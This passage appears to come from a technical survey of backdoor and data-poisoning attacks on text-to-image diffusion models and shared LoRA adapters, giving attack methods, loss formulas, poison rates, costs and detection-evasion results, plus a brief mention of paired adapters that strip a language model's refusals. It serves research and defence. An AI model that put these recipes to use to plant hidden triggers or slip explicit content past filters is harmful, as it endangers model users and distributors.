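BadBlocks thus needed about 30% of BadT2I's memory and 19% of its time, which makes the attack feasible on a consumer graphics card. The other two comparisons are less convincing. Wang, Guo and colleagues needed only 64 seconds to plant a RickRolling backdoor, so the 3.2-hour figure must be for a different procedure. The figure for VillanDiffusion is based on training every weight, but Chou and colleagues used a small LoRA for their caption triggers.

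BadBlocks worked on three models:

| Model | ASR | FID, clean model | FID, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 99.95% | 17.98 | 18.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 99.82% | 24.74 | 22.23 |
| Realistic Vision 4.0 | 99.97% | 19.97 | 19.37 |

On version 1.5, the FID rose by about 4%. Wu and colleagues report a rise of 73.4% for a method that trains the whole U-Net at the same poison rate. In BadT2I's own experiments, where the frozen teacher protected ordinary pictures, the rise was at most 3.6%. The careful choice of layers may therefore matter less for image quality than Wu and colleagues' comparison suggests.

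Training the normalisation layers and the transformer blocks together planted the backdoor, but training one type of layer alone did not. Ordinary pictures became worse unless the attacker also trained the ResNet layers, the convolutional parts of the U-Net. Adding more blocks did not help, and adding too many weakened the backdoor. Below a poison rate of 10%, the model still produced the target, but without fine detail.

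The small change also makes the backdoor harder to detect. Most cross-attention layers keep their original weights, so a detector that averages their attention maps measures mostly normal behaviour. With five triggers, such a detector caught about 10% of triggered prompts, compared with 94% to 97% when the attacker trained without BadBlocks.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEDiff*, reduced the number of timesteps as well. An ordinary attack trains the network on timesteps drawn from the whole range, but they found that only a subset is critical for planting a backdoor. They also found that backdoor training makes gradients, which determine how each weight changes, build up abnormally. Their attack, STEBA, uses both findings. It was up to 15.07 times faster than ordinary backdoor training and used 82% less memory.

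The backdoor still had measurable effects despite the faster training. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, a September 2026 defence study by other researchers, tested STEBA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared how images developed from noise with and without the trigger. It reports a consistent difference for STEBA, and also for BadT2I, EvilEdit and RickRolling.

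These attacks can also work with very little data. *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs ten crafted samples. EvilEdit needs none, and an earlier attack tested by Wang, Guo and colleagues used six. Dai and colleagues also object that earlier attacks rely on unnatural prompts that are hard to read, so part of their aim was a more natural trigger.

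### A meaning as the trigger

Defenders can look for a fixed trigger by trying many words or by altering the prompt slightly and watching for a sudden change in the picture. SemBD, which Chen, Jiang and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, avoids a fixed wording. Its trigger is a combination of subject, action, object and scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. Different sentences with this meaning activate the backdoor, including "Across the yard, a cat gracefully pursued the butterfly."

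The attacker writes 11 versions of the sentence and adjusts the key and value matrices so that all of them produce the target's output. For each matrix, the loss has the form

Σ_i ‖W*c_i − Wc_ta‖² + λ Σ_j ‖W*s_j − Ws_j‖²

The vectors c_i come from the 11 sentences. The vectors s_j come from fragments that contain only part of the meaning, and the second sum keeps their output unchanged. This is EvilEdit's least-squares problem with more triggers and more protected phrases, but Chen, Jiang and colleagues solve it with 800 small training steps instead of with a formula.

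The method generalises to new sentences because prompts with similar meanings have similar vectors, and multiplying similar vectors by the same matrix gives similar results. If two prompts' vectors differ by at most ε, their outputs differ by at most ε times the norm of the matrix. This implies that the backdoor fades gradually as a prompt's meaning moves away from the trigger's.

The researchers tested the attack with 100 sentences written by GPT-5 that were not used in training. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 100 activated the backdoor. Across five pairs of triggers and targets, the average attack success rate was 99.94% on version 1.5 and 99.63% on SDXL.

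The effect on ordinary pictures was small but measurable. On version 1.5, the FID improved from 24.49 to 23.83, while the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell from 26.44 to 25.32. Given the same prompt and noise, the backdoored model's pictures differed from the clean model's by an LPIPS of 0.33, compared with 0.19 for EvilEdit.

The bigger cost is accidental activation. The table shows how often prompts with an incomplete meaning produced the target.

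| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| No subject | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| No action | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| No object | 3.0% | 0% |
| No scene | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two elements missing | 0% | 2.0% |
| Similar meaning | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | 0% | 0% |

SDXL's text vectors probably explain its higher rates. Even unrelated prompts had a similarity of 0.78 to the trigger on SDXL, compared with 0.19 on version 1.5. Prompts without a subject reached 0.91, close to the 0.94 of complete triggers, so an edit that responds to every complete trigger will also respond to many incomplete ones.

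In a separate test without protection, 77.78% of fragments of the trigger sentences activated the backdoor on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 80.85% did on SDXL. Protection reduced these rates to 3.04% and 5.72%. Stronger protection sometimes prevented more accidental activations, but it also made the backdoor less reliable, especially on SDXL.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues also chose targets with several related things instead of one, which spreads the network's attention across the picture. One attention-based detector caught 25.8% of triggered prompts when the target was of this kind and 100% when it was a single object. Much of SemBD's stealth therefore comes from the choice of target rather than from using a meaning as the trigger.

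### When several backdoors share one model

Most of these experiments plant a single backdoor. In *Awakening the Hydra* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues simulated eight attackers who changed Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another. Together they planted between 50 and 500 backdoors, each of which turned one concept into another, such as sunglasses into a sandwich.

The table compares results for 50 and 500 backdoors, using prompts from the LAION dataset. People judged whether the pictures showed the right thing.

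| Attack | ASR | Clean prompts drawn correctly | FID (clean model: 18.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 78.3% → 25.8% | 60.1% → 22.4% | 40.1 → 80.9 |
| RickRolling | 74.2% → 62.7% | 91.3% → 80.8% | 21.4 → 22.5 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0% → 0% | 35.8% → 29.7% | 20.7 → 23.2 |
| Hydra | 98.8% → 97.5% | 98.3% → 96.6% | 18.9 → 20.1 |

EvilEdit's collapse is consistent with its formula, because every edit also moves words that resemble its trigger, and each attacker starts from matrices that earlier attackers have changed. The 768 dimensions have enough room for a few edits but not for hundreds. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper prints identical EvilEdit results for all three of its datasets, which suggests that the researchers measured them only once.

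VillanDiffusion's score of zero is weak evidence of how well it works alone. Chen, Jiang and colleagues measured an ASR of 90.8% for it on the same model. Its caption attack usually targets one fixed picture, so it may be poorly suited to a test with hundreds of different objects.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the general decline to two kinds of conflict. Different attackers may tie the same word to incompatible pictures, and the cross-attention patterns of different backdoors may overlap, so the network matches words to the wrong parts of the picture.

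The paper's own attack, Hydra, tries to avoid these conflicts in two stages. It first searches a list of rare words for triggers that move their assigned concepts towards the target. It lowers a candidate's score if the word changes the prompt's meaning too much, bunches the triggered prompts together or disturbs other concepts. Hydra then trains the text encoder to keep the triggered concepts apart, before training the encoder and the denoising network together.

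In that training, the attacker adds a trigger to some ordinary captions without changing the pictures. These samples teach the model to ignore the trigger unless the caption also contains its assigned concept. A prompt with "sunglasses" and the right trigger produces a sandwich, but the same trigger next to another word should have no effect.

The choice of triggers and the training method both matter. In a test with 50 backdoors, random triggers with the full training method reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.5%, but the model drew only 45.3% of clean prompts correctly. With well-chosen triggers and ordinary fine-tuning, the ASR was 85.0% and the model drew 82.7% of clean prompts correctly.

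Hydra also remained effective alongside other attacks on the same model. When five different attacks followed it, its ASR fell from 98.8% to 89.2%. The drop was smaller when Hydra came later in the sequence, and its ASR fell only to 97.9% when it came last. This stress test does not record what happens on model-sharing sites, but it shows that a later backdoor does not reliably erase an earlier one.

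### Which results extend beyond Stable Diffusion 1.x

The original experiments for BadT2I, EvilEdit and VillanDiffusion's caption triggers used only Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. BadBlocks added version 2.1 and Realistic Vision. SemBD was tested on SDXL, and Hydra on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose denoising network is a transformer.

| Model | Hydra's ASR | Clean prompts drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|
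| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| SDXL | 96.6% | 96.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 94.7% | 96.1% |

People judged 100 images per model, so the differences between the three are too small to show that the newer models resist the attack better. Hydra also trains the text encoder, so its success on Stable Diffusion 3.5 doesn't show how much of the backdoor is in the transformer.

BadT2I's loss compares only noise predictions, so an attacker could use the same basic loss on a transformer. EvilEdit would need more adaptation because it edits cross-attention layers, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 has no separate layers of that kind. Wang, Guo and colleagues write that EvilEdit works on any text-to-image diffusion model because it edits those layers. Stable Diffusion 3.5's transformer processes text and image vectors together and updates both as they pass through the network. EvilEdit's formula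 requires the trigger's vector at every layer it edits, and in this design that vector depends on the rest of the prompt, the unfinished image and the timestep.

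## Attacks that only supply training images and captions

Most of the attacks described so far require editing a model's weights or changing its training loss. In this section, the attacker supplies only images and captions, and the victim introduces the backdoor by fine-tuning an open model on them as usual. This gives the attacker much less control, because the training doesn't use a frozen teacher model to preserve normal outputs and the victim may filter the data first.

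### What mislabelled images do to a model

The simplest version copies BadNets. Pan and colleagues, who published their garbage-truck experiment in 2023 and presented it at the conference NeurIPS in 2024, stamped only images from ImageNette's other nine classes, which they then captioned as garbage trucks. The table breaks down the 1,000 pictures that the model drew from the garbage-truck caption at a poison rate of 10%:

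| Picture | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong subject, with the stamp | 54.0% |
| Garbage truck, with the stamp | 19.4% |
| Wrong subject, no stamp | 0.5% |
| Garbage truck, no stamp | 26.1% |

The second row is surprising because no training image showed a garbage truck with the stamp. The network had linked the stamp to the caption and combined that link with what it had learned about garbage trucks.

Pan and colleagues call the stamp the trigger, as in BadNets, but in an image generator the stamp is part of the output and the words "garbage truck" trigger it. They found that the stamp appeared more often in the generated pictures than in the training images with the same caption. ImageNette's classes are about equal in size, so at a 10% poison rate roughly half of the training images captioned "garbage truck" carried the stamp, compared with 73.4% of the generated ones. The increase occurred at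 every poison rate they compared. Classifier-free guidance may contribute, since it exaggerates whatever distinguishes one prompt from others.

At a poison rate of 1%, most of the stamped pictures still showed the right subject, but at 10% most showed the wrong one. Pan and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on pictures from lightly poisoned generators suffered less from the poisoning than classifiers trained on the original data. They also found that stamping images that appear several times in the training set made the model copy its training data more and made the poisoning more harmful.

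Mislabelled pairs are easy to filter out. The builders of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned images from the web, used CLIP to measure the similarity between each image and its caption, and discarded pairs that scored below 0.3. A picture of a church captioned "garbage truck" would probably fail that test, and a person looking through the data would notice it too. The attacks below therefore use images that fit their captions.

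### A caption that leaves out the bias

*Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025), the final version of a 2024 paper, presents an attack that exploits the details captions leave out. For example, "a president writing a letter" is a fair caption for a picture of a bald president in a red tie. A model trained on hundreds of such pairs learns to add the baldness and the tie, though the caption mentions neither.

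The attacker chooses a bias and two trigger words, a noun and a verb or adjective. GPT-4 writes prompts that contain the bias and both words, and Midjourney generates images from them. The attacker then deletes the bias from each prompt and uses the remaining text as the caption. For example, a prompt that began "Photorealistic black doctor, reading ancient medical texts" still describes its image correctly without the word "black". The attacker keeps only the pairs that reach LAION's similarity threshold of 0.3, which about 78% did.

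Enough real pictures would be hard to find. Naseh and colleagues counted 1,005 captions in LAION-400M that contain both "president" and "writing", and only one of the images showed a bald president in a red tie. They found 88 captions with both "Einstein" and "writing", and none of the images showed a top hat.

The training set has 400 poisoned pairs, 400 ordinary pairs with only the first trigger word and 400 with only the second. The 800 ordinary pairs teach the model not to produce the bias when only one of the words appears. In the main tests, the set contains no other data, so a third of it is poisoned.

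The table gives the results from the 2024 version of the paper. Each value is based on 6,000 images generated from 300 prompts that contain both trigger words.

| Trigger words | Bias | Model | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | SDXL | 64.6% | 12.0% |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | SDXL | 68.8% | 43.9% |
| professor, cinematic | Woman | SDXL | 68.5% | 8.6% |
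| president, writing | Yellow wall | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 50.2% | 13.5% |
| doctor, reading | Dark skin | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 80.8% | 18.2% |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 47.4% | 6.9% |

The paper's abstract describes a four- to eightfold increase in bias. That fits five of the six rows, if 3.7 is rounded to four. The exception is "Chinese" and "eating", where the increase was only 1.6-fold because clean SDXL already drew an old person 43.9% of the time.

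Success rates were higher when the researchers used one short prompt per bias and changed only the starting noise. On average, about 94% of those images showed the bias, and every image of a doctor did. The results from varied prompts are a better guide to what users would see. A rate well below 100% also helps the attacker, because users are more likely to become suspicious if every image of a president shows them bald.

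The counts were made with the vision-language model LLaVA, which agreed with human judges on 97.6% of the images checked for skin colour and 90.4% of those checked for top hats, so counting errors cannot explain the large differences in the table. The triggered pictures matched their prompts about as well as a clean model's did. For the bald president, the average CLIP score was 19.7, compared with 19.8 for the clean model.

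The professor backdoor often activated with only one of its two trigger words, and "professor" had most of the effect. On its own, it made the backdoored SDXL draw a woman 59.7% of the time, only about nine percentage points less than both words together. These accidental activations became less frequent when Naseh and colleagues added more ordinary image-caption pairs with one trigger word.

The attack costs little. Midjourney charged 2 to 3 cents per generation, and about 500 generations gave 400 usable pictures, so the paper puts the cost of the images at $10 to $15. Generating the prompts with GPT-4 cost another $2.80. The estimate leaves out the 800 ordinary pairs, which would roughly triple the bill if the attacker bought them the same way, although existing collections of Midjourney pictures can supply some of them. The victim pays for the training. The full study used over 200,000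 generated images and hundreds of fine-tuned models.

A planted bias is hard to find for someone who doesn't know the trigger words or the bias itself. *AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) later introduced an automated method for finding and reducing such biases and demonstrated it on Stable Diffusion 2.

### A copyrighted picture in pieces

*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes SilentBadDiffusion, an attack that makes a model reproduce a particular picture that never appeared in its training data. In the paper's scenario, the attacker owns the picture's copyright and wants to sue the company that trained the model.

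A language model that can process images lists the picture's main elements, typically about five, and describes each one briefly. Other models cut out each element and paint a new scene around it, and the new image's caption includes that element's description. If the original showed a red lighthouse and a striped boat, for example, one poisoned image might put the lighthouse on a city square and another might put the boat on a river. The trigger is a prompt that joins all the descriptions, which leads the trained model to combine the elements in one image.

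The researchers counted an output as a copy if SSCD, a copy-detection network, scored its similarity to the original above 0.5. In tests on pictures of Pokémon characters, the closest poisoned image scored 0.44 on average, while the closest clean image scored 0.49. Someone searching the training data for near-copies of the original would therefore tend to find clean images first.

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attacked 20 pictures from each of two collections. The table shows the share of triggered images that counted as copies.

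| Poison rate | Pokémon characters | Midjourney pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 17.1% |
| 10% | 32.9% | 47.6% |
| 15% | 37.3% | 55.2% |

The paper's title refers to a comparison of Stable Diffusion versions 1.1 to 1.5. At a poison rate of 10%, the copy rate for Midjourney pictures rose from 18.1% on version 1.1 to 47.6% on 1.4, then fell to 45.5% on 1.5. Wang, Shen and colleagues argue that better models are better at combining several elements of a prompt, which the attack relies on. The five versions share a basic design and differ in how long they were trained, so the result is only indirect evidence about SDXL or newer models.

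The lawsuit seems less practical than the attack, because the claimant would have put the pieces into the training data, and a defendant who traced them would have a strong defense. Still, a claimant who can try a prompt hundreds of times needs the model to generate only a few copies. *ME* (2025) builds on SilentBadDiffusion and assumes the same motive.

### Poisoned images that don't show the target

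In both attacks, the poisoned images visibly contain the target or a piece of it. This doesn't hinder the attack when the target is a red tie, but a content filter could remove explicit or violent images before training, even if their captions fit well.

*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2026) avoids this problem. It claims to be the first "clean-label" backdoor attack on text-to-image models, in which each poisoned image matches its caption. Naseh and colleagues had already used matching pairs, as had Wang, Shen and colleagues, so the claim holds only in a narrower sense. The attack is new in that its poisoned images look like ordinary pictures of something else.

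PaperNotes, a site that summarises research papers, gives the details and figures that follow. The attacker starts with an ordinary image, whose latent is z_s, and a picture of the target, whose latent is z_t. A small change δ moves the first latent towards the second:

minimise ‖z_s + δ − z_t‖², with no value in δ larger than 0.10

The decoder turns the changed latent back into a picture that looks almost the same as the original. In one scenario, the source images show clothed women and the target is a nude woman. The other scenarios use tableware as the source and a handgun as the target, and a person as the source and a skeleton as the target.

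The trigger combines a synonym with a sentence structure. For example, "A happy woman is talking on cell phone" becomes "When talking on cell phone, the female is very happy". The attacker wants the backdoor to activate only when both changes are present, so they add normal images whose captions contain only the synonym or only the new structure. Without these samples, captions with just one change activated the backdoor more than 80% of the time. With three of each kind for every poisoned sample, the rates fell to 1.9% and 4.7%.

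The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 3,300 clean samples, 50 poisoned samples and 300 of the extra samples, so about 1.4% of the training data was poisoned. On average across the three scenarios, people judged that 97.2% of the triggered images showed the target. With only 30 poisoned samples, that share was 87.5%.

Two earlier attacks that used mismatched image-caption pairs did slightly better, at 97.8% and 99.9%, but a content filter flagged all of their poisoned images and none of the new ones. Three people reviewed 50 poisoned and 150 clean pairs and judged all the poisoned pairs consistent.

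The attack's 97% success rate from 50 samples is hard to explain. Latent values typically vary by about 1 from their average by the time they reach Stable Diffusion's denoising network, so a change of at most 0.10 leaves a clothed woman's latent much closer to the original picture than to the target. The suggested explanation, that small changes in latent space carry a lot of meaning, does not quite account for the result. Adding a little random noise to the images reduced the attack's success almost to zero, though it made the pictures visibly grainy. All of these tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5.

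### A logo that needs no trigger

An attack can also work without a trigger. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of a toy in many places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. When they prompted the model with "a cozy campfire scene", the toy appeared in every picture. The model had learned the toy as a general feature of pictures.

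"Silent Branding Attack" (CVPR 2025) poisons training data for advertising. It relies on diffusion models learning to reproduce visual patterns that recur in their training images, even when prompts don't mention them. An automated process edits a brand's logo into existing images where it looks natural, such as on a backpack, and leaves the captions unchanged. A model fine-tuned on the edited dataset then adds the logo to pictures that have nothing to do with the brand.

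Jang and colleagues tested eight invented logos on SDXL with two datasets, one of high-quality Midjourney images and one of tarot cards for teaching a style.

| Training images with the logo | Midjourney set | Tarot set |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

The last two columns show the percentage of generated images that contained the logo. When every training image contained it, the attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (27.6% and 44.9%) and on the transformer model FLUX (23.9% and 33.9%). The fine-tuned models' images matched prompts almost exactly as well as before, and the tarot style was only slightly weaker.

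People and GPT-4o rarely rejected the edited images when they saw them one at a time, but GPT-4o could spot the repeated logo when given several at once. A company that checks training images individually would therefore miss the pattern.

The logo can also spread to a second model fine-tuned on a poisoned model's pictures, as might happen when people share generated images online. In the most successful of four trials, the logo appeared in 51% of the first model's pictures and 43% of the second's. In the least successful, the rate fell from 18% to 7%.

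Silent Branding is a data poisoning attack that can make a logo appear with any prompt. It has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the sense used here. Jang and colleagues also distinguish their method from backdoors, but for a different reason. They describe backdoor attacks as needing access to the weights or to the system that runs the model. Because Silent Branding needs no trigger, anyone who generates a few dozen ordinary pictures with the finished model will probably see the logo, though they may not realise that someone planted it.

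A variant does use trigger words. Jang and colleagues linked the logo either to the phrase "4K, high quality", which many people add to their prompts, or to the word "backpack". This version counts as a backdoor as long as other prompts rarely produce the logo. It also needs far less poison:

| Poison rate | "4K, high quality" | "backpack" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 45.5% | 48.5% |
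| 10% | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 65.0% | 78.5% |

Poisoning 5% of the images with a trigger worked about as well as poisoning all of them without one. The overall poison rate understates how often the logo appears with the trigger during training. If backpacks are rare in the dataset and most of them carry the logo, the model trains on few examples of backpacks without it.

Nightshade, a poisoning method that Shawn Shan and others published in 2023, also relies on this scarcity. It attacks one concept, so that a model asked for a dog draws a cat, for example. Naseh and colleagues describe its poisoned images as visually identical to normal ones. They explain that a fairly small number is enough because even a common word such as "dog" appears in only a small part of a large training set. Nightshade adds no separate trigger, so it affects everyone who asks for a dog. It is still similar to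 some backdoors. The attack by Pan and colleagues also needs only a class name as its trigger, and a user who never asks for garbage trucks would not notice either kind of attack on that class.

### How much poison pretraining would take

All of these attacks have worked in fine-tuning, where the victim trains a finished model further on a fairly small dataset. A backdoor planted during pretraining, the original training on hundreds of millions of web images, would reach far more people, since everyone who later downloaded the model would get it.

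Wang, Shen and colleagues provide the most useful measurements. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with varying numbers of poisoned and clean images. The rows below are ordered by poison rate.

| Poisoned images | Clean images | Poison rate | Copies among triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.2% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.9% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.6% |
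| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.7% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.1% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0% |

The attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned images rather than their number. The model made copies about as often with 118 poisoned images among 30,000 clean ones as with 36 among 10,000. If the same pattern held in pretraining, a few hundred poisoned images in a set of 400 million would have no effect.

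The attack in Backdooring Bias tolerated dilution better, possibly because adding a tie to a president is easier than rebuilding a whole picture. Naseh and colleagues mixed their 400 poisoned pairs into fine-tuning sets of 10,000 to 200,000 samples. Even the model trained on the largest set, where the poison rate was 0.2%, showed the bias clearly more often than a clean model.

Poisoning 0.2% of LAION-400M would take 800,000 pictures. At the prices Naseh and colleagues paid, and with four in five usable, these would cost $20,000 to $30,000. A company or government could afford that, but getting so many pictures into someone else's dataset would be much harder than making them.

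For a rare trigger, the poisoned share of captions containing the trigger words may matter more than the overall poisoning rate. LAION-400M has 1,005 captions with both "president" and "writing", so 400 added poisoned pairs would make up 28% of the captions containing both words. "Professor" and "cinematic" occur together in seven captions, so 400 poisoned pairs would make up 98%. If so, a few hundred samples might plant a bias even among 400 million. However, a model also learns about presidents and about writing from many thousands of other captions, and in pretraining it might train on each poisoned pair only a few times.

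None of these studies tested the attacks in pretraining on that scale. Naseh and colleagues chose fine-tuning because training from scratch was too expensive. Wang, Shen and colleagues tried to imitate the continued training that led from Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5, but their largest dataset had about 60,000 images. A backdoor from pretraining would also have to survive any later training. When Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models again on 5,000 to 50,000 clean samples, the bias weakened as the amount of clean data grew, but stayed above that of a clean model.

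## Backdoors in LoRA files and personalised concepts

An attacker can train on poisoned data themselves, rather than wait for a victim to do it, and share only the result as a small file that people add to a model they already have. Such files developed from methods for teaching a model a new word.

### Teaching a model one new word

Stable Diffusion can draw dogs, but not a particular person's dog. Two methods from 2022 can teach it that dog from a handful of pictures, each with a caption containing a made-up name such as "[V] dog". Textual Inversion adds the name to the text encoder's dictionary and learns a vector for it, without changing the denoising network. DreamBooth builds the name from tokens already in the dictionary and trains the denoising network to link them to the dog.

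Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, turned both methods into attacks by using pictures that didn't match their captions. If the captions mention a "[V] car" and the pictures show a dog, the model learns to draw that dog when a prompt contains "[V] car". Four to six pictures were enough. The target can be a particular object or person; in one demonstration, the words "young people" produced Donald Trump's face.

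The table compares the two versions. The success rates are averages over 15 target objects.

| | Textual Inversion | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| Part trained | Text encoder (a new dictionary entry) | Denoising network |
| Training steps | 2,000 | 300 |
| ASR with "[V] car" | 98.7% | 85.0% |
| ASR with "[V] fridge" | 100% | 98.9% |
| Ordinary objects drawn correctly without the trigger | 99–100% | 6–43% |

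The last row matters most because the user would notice the failure immediately. When the researchers asked the DreamBooth models for a backpack, only 9% of the pictures showed one. Huang and colleagues say this happens because DreamBooth has to give new meaning to tokens the model already uses. The network must draw a dog for "[V] car" and still draw cars for "car", even though both prompts contain the same word.

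Textual Inversion avoids this conflict because it doesn't change the existing words. It can also register an everyday phrase such as "beautiful car" as a single new entry, so a user might type the trigger without knowing it. If the model is a version of Stable Diffusion, comparing its dictionary with the published one would immediately reveal any additions, although Huang and colleagues think a defender would struggle to find the new entry among tens of thousands of others.

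The attack also works less often when the training pictures show different subjects. When three of the six pictures showed the dog and three showed ordinary cars, Textual Inversion's success rate with "[V] car" fell from 100% to 75%. With one picture of the dog and five of cars, it was 1%.

### What a LoRA file contains

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, lets people change much more of a model while still sharing only a small file. Edward Hu and others introduced it for language models in *LoRA* (2021). Training leaves each original matrix W as it is and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

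W′ = W + s · BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. The number s is the adapter's strength, which users can set with a slider.

In the widest cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each key matrix turns 768 text values into 1,280, so it has 1,280 × 768 = 983,040 weights. A rank-4 LoRA for one of these matrices has 4 × (1,280 + 768) = 8,192 weights, or 0.8% as many.

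For an input x, the update adds s · B(Ax) to the layer's output. At rank 4, Ax is only four numbers, so the update can react to just four features of the input. This is still plenty for a backdoor, since TWIST, the attack that edited one layer of the text encoder, used a change of rank 1.

Users can keep the LoRA file separate or merge it into the model by permanently adding BA to W. As *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) notes, a merged adapter doesn't slow the model down. When several adapters are active at once, the software adds all their updates to W.

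### Why people load files from strangers

A typical LoRA does one thing, such as drawing a certain character or imitating oil paint. Someone who wants that character in oil paint loads both LoRAs. Many creators merge LoRAs like these into a new file and publish it. In 2025, a search for "lora merge" on the model-sharing site Civitai gave 20,802 results.

That count comes from *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, June 2026), a study of poisoned adapters. LoRA files are usually between 2 and 200 megabytes. The study cites a case study by the cloud company Runpod, which reports that Civitai trained 868,069 LoRAs a month. That figure comes from a supplier's publicity and counts trained files, many of which may never have been published. The researchers chose seven LoRAs for their experiments, each with between 220 and 1.1 million downloads.

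Users choose adapters by their preview pictures, descriptions and ratings, none of which would reveal a backdoor. Many adapters come with an activation word that the user has to type to get the advertised style. Sharing sites call this harmless word a "trigger word", but it is unrelated to a backdoor's trigger.

### MasqLoRA does its advertised job

*When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes MasqLoRA, an adapter that performs its stated function but also contains a hidden backdoor. In the main example, the adapter generates images of cars, but a prompt for a "cool car" produces a cat.

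Ordinary data poisoning did not achieve this. When the researchers trained a standard LoRA on a dataset with 30% poisoned samples, the backdoor worked only about 5% of the time. The problem is that the prompts "car" and "cool car" have similar vectors, and similar vectors also made some of VillanDiffusion's caption triggers fail. Lyu and colleagues argue that LoRA's low rank makes this worse.

MasqLoRA therefore changes the trigger's vector as well. It trains adapters for the text encoder and the denoising network together. For poisoned samples, it adds the loss

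L_con = (1 − s_cat)² + (1 + s_car)²

where s_cat and s_car are the cosine similarities between the trigger's vector and the original vectors for "cat" and "car". The first term pulls the trigger towards "cat", and the second pushes it away from "car". The total loss is

L = w(t) · ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² + λ · L_con

For clean samples, w(t) is 1 and the second term is absent. For poisoned samples, w(t) = 1 + 5t/T, so a poisoned sample at the noisiest step has six times the weight of a clean one. The model determines a picture's overall composition at those noisy steps, and a cat needs a different composition from a car.

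Lyu and colleagues say L_con is meant to make the trigger an exact alias for the target, but the formula can give a lower loss when the two don't match exactly. If "cat" and "car" had a similarity of 0.5, a trigger vector that matched the target "cat" exactly would give a loss of 0 + 1.5² = 2.25. A vector with a similarity of 0.5 to "cat" and −0.5 to "car" would give a loss of only 0.5. The denoising loss, which uses pictures of cats, probably keeps the trigger associated with the target.

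| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, ordinary poisoned LoRA | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| ASR, MasqLoRA | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| CLIP score on clean prompts, harmless LoRA | 32.36 | 32.61 |
| CLIP score on clean prompts, MasqLoRA | 31.42 | 32.01 |

On clean prompts, the pictures matched the text slightly less well than those from a harmless LoRA, but few users would notice. The success rates are averages over three targets (a cat, a dog and a plane), with 5,000 pictures for each. All came from the prompt "a photo of a cool car", so the test doesn't measure how reliably the backdoor works in longer or differently worded prompts.

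The researchers also hid explicit and violent targets in adapters for six art styles, using "high-quality" as the trigger. These backdoors worked 75% to 88% of the time. People often add that phrase to their prompts, so many users would soon see the unwanted pictures and report the file.

The weight λ also needs care. When it was too high, the word "car" on its own began to produce cats.

### Two adapters that are harmless apart

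*LoRango*, published in September 2026, describes a backdoor that needs no trigger in the prompt. The attacker publishes two adapters, called the Signature and the Payload, each with a useful function of its own. The backdoor activates when someone loads both. Earlier that year, Sihao Ding described a similar attack on language models, in which adapters that seemed harmless on their own stopped a model from refusing requests when combined.

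If a network only added and multiplied by fixed numbers, two updates that did nothing separately would also do nothing together. The denoising network, however, contains layers that multiply two sets of features, after passing one of them through a curve called GELU, written φ below. LoRango uses these layers to produce a change of roughly

u · [φ(b + δ) − φ(b)]

The Payload supplies two branches that normally cancel and u, the direction of the change. The Signature supplies a code that shifts one branch by δ. If the user loads only the Payload, δ is 0 and the branches cancel. If the user loads only the Signature, there is no u. If the user loads both, the change is about 1.95u when, for example, b = 0 and δ = 2.

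Each Payload responds to its partner's code. The codes of different pairs point in nearly unrelated directions, so the wrong Signature produces only a small shift, which would be about 0.03u with δ = 0.05. The attack repeats this arrangement in several layers. In one test, it succeeded 46% of the time with one layer and 99% with eight.

| Adapters loaded | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
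| Signature only | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Payload only | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Both | 98.7% | 97.9% |

Each figure is the share of 3,000 pictures that showed the target, as judged by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mismatched adapters rarely set off the backdoor. They produced the target in 6 of 1,200 pictures with four pairs, and in none of 5,600 with eight pairs.

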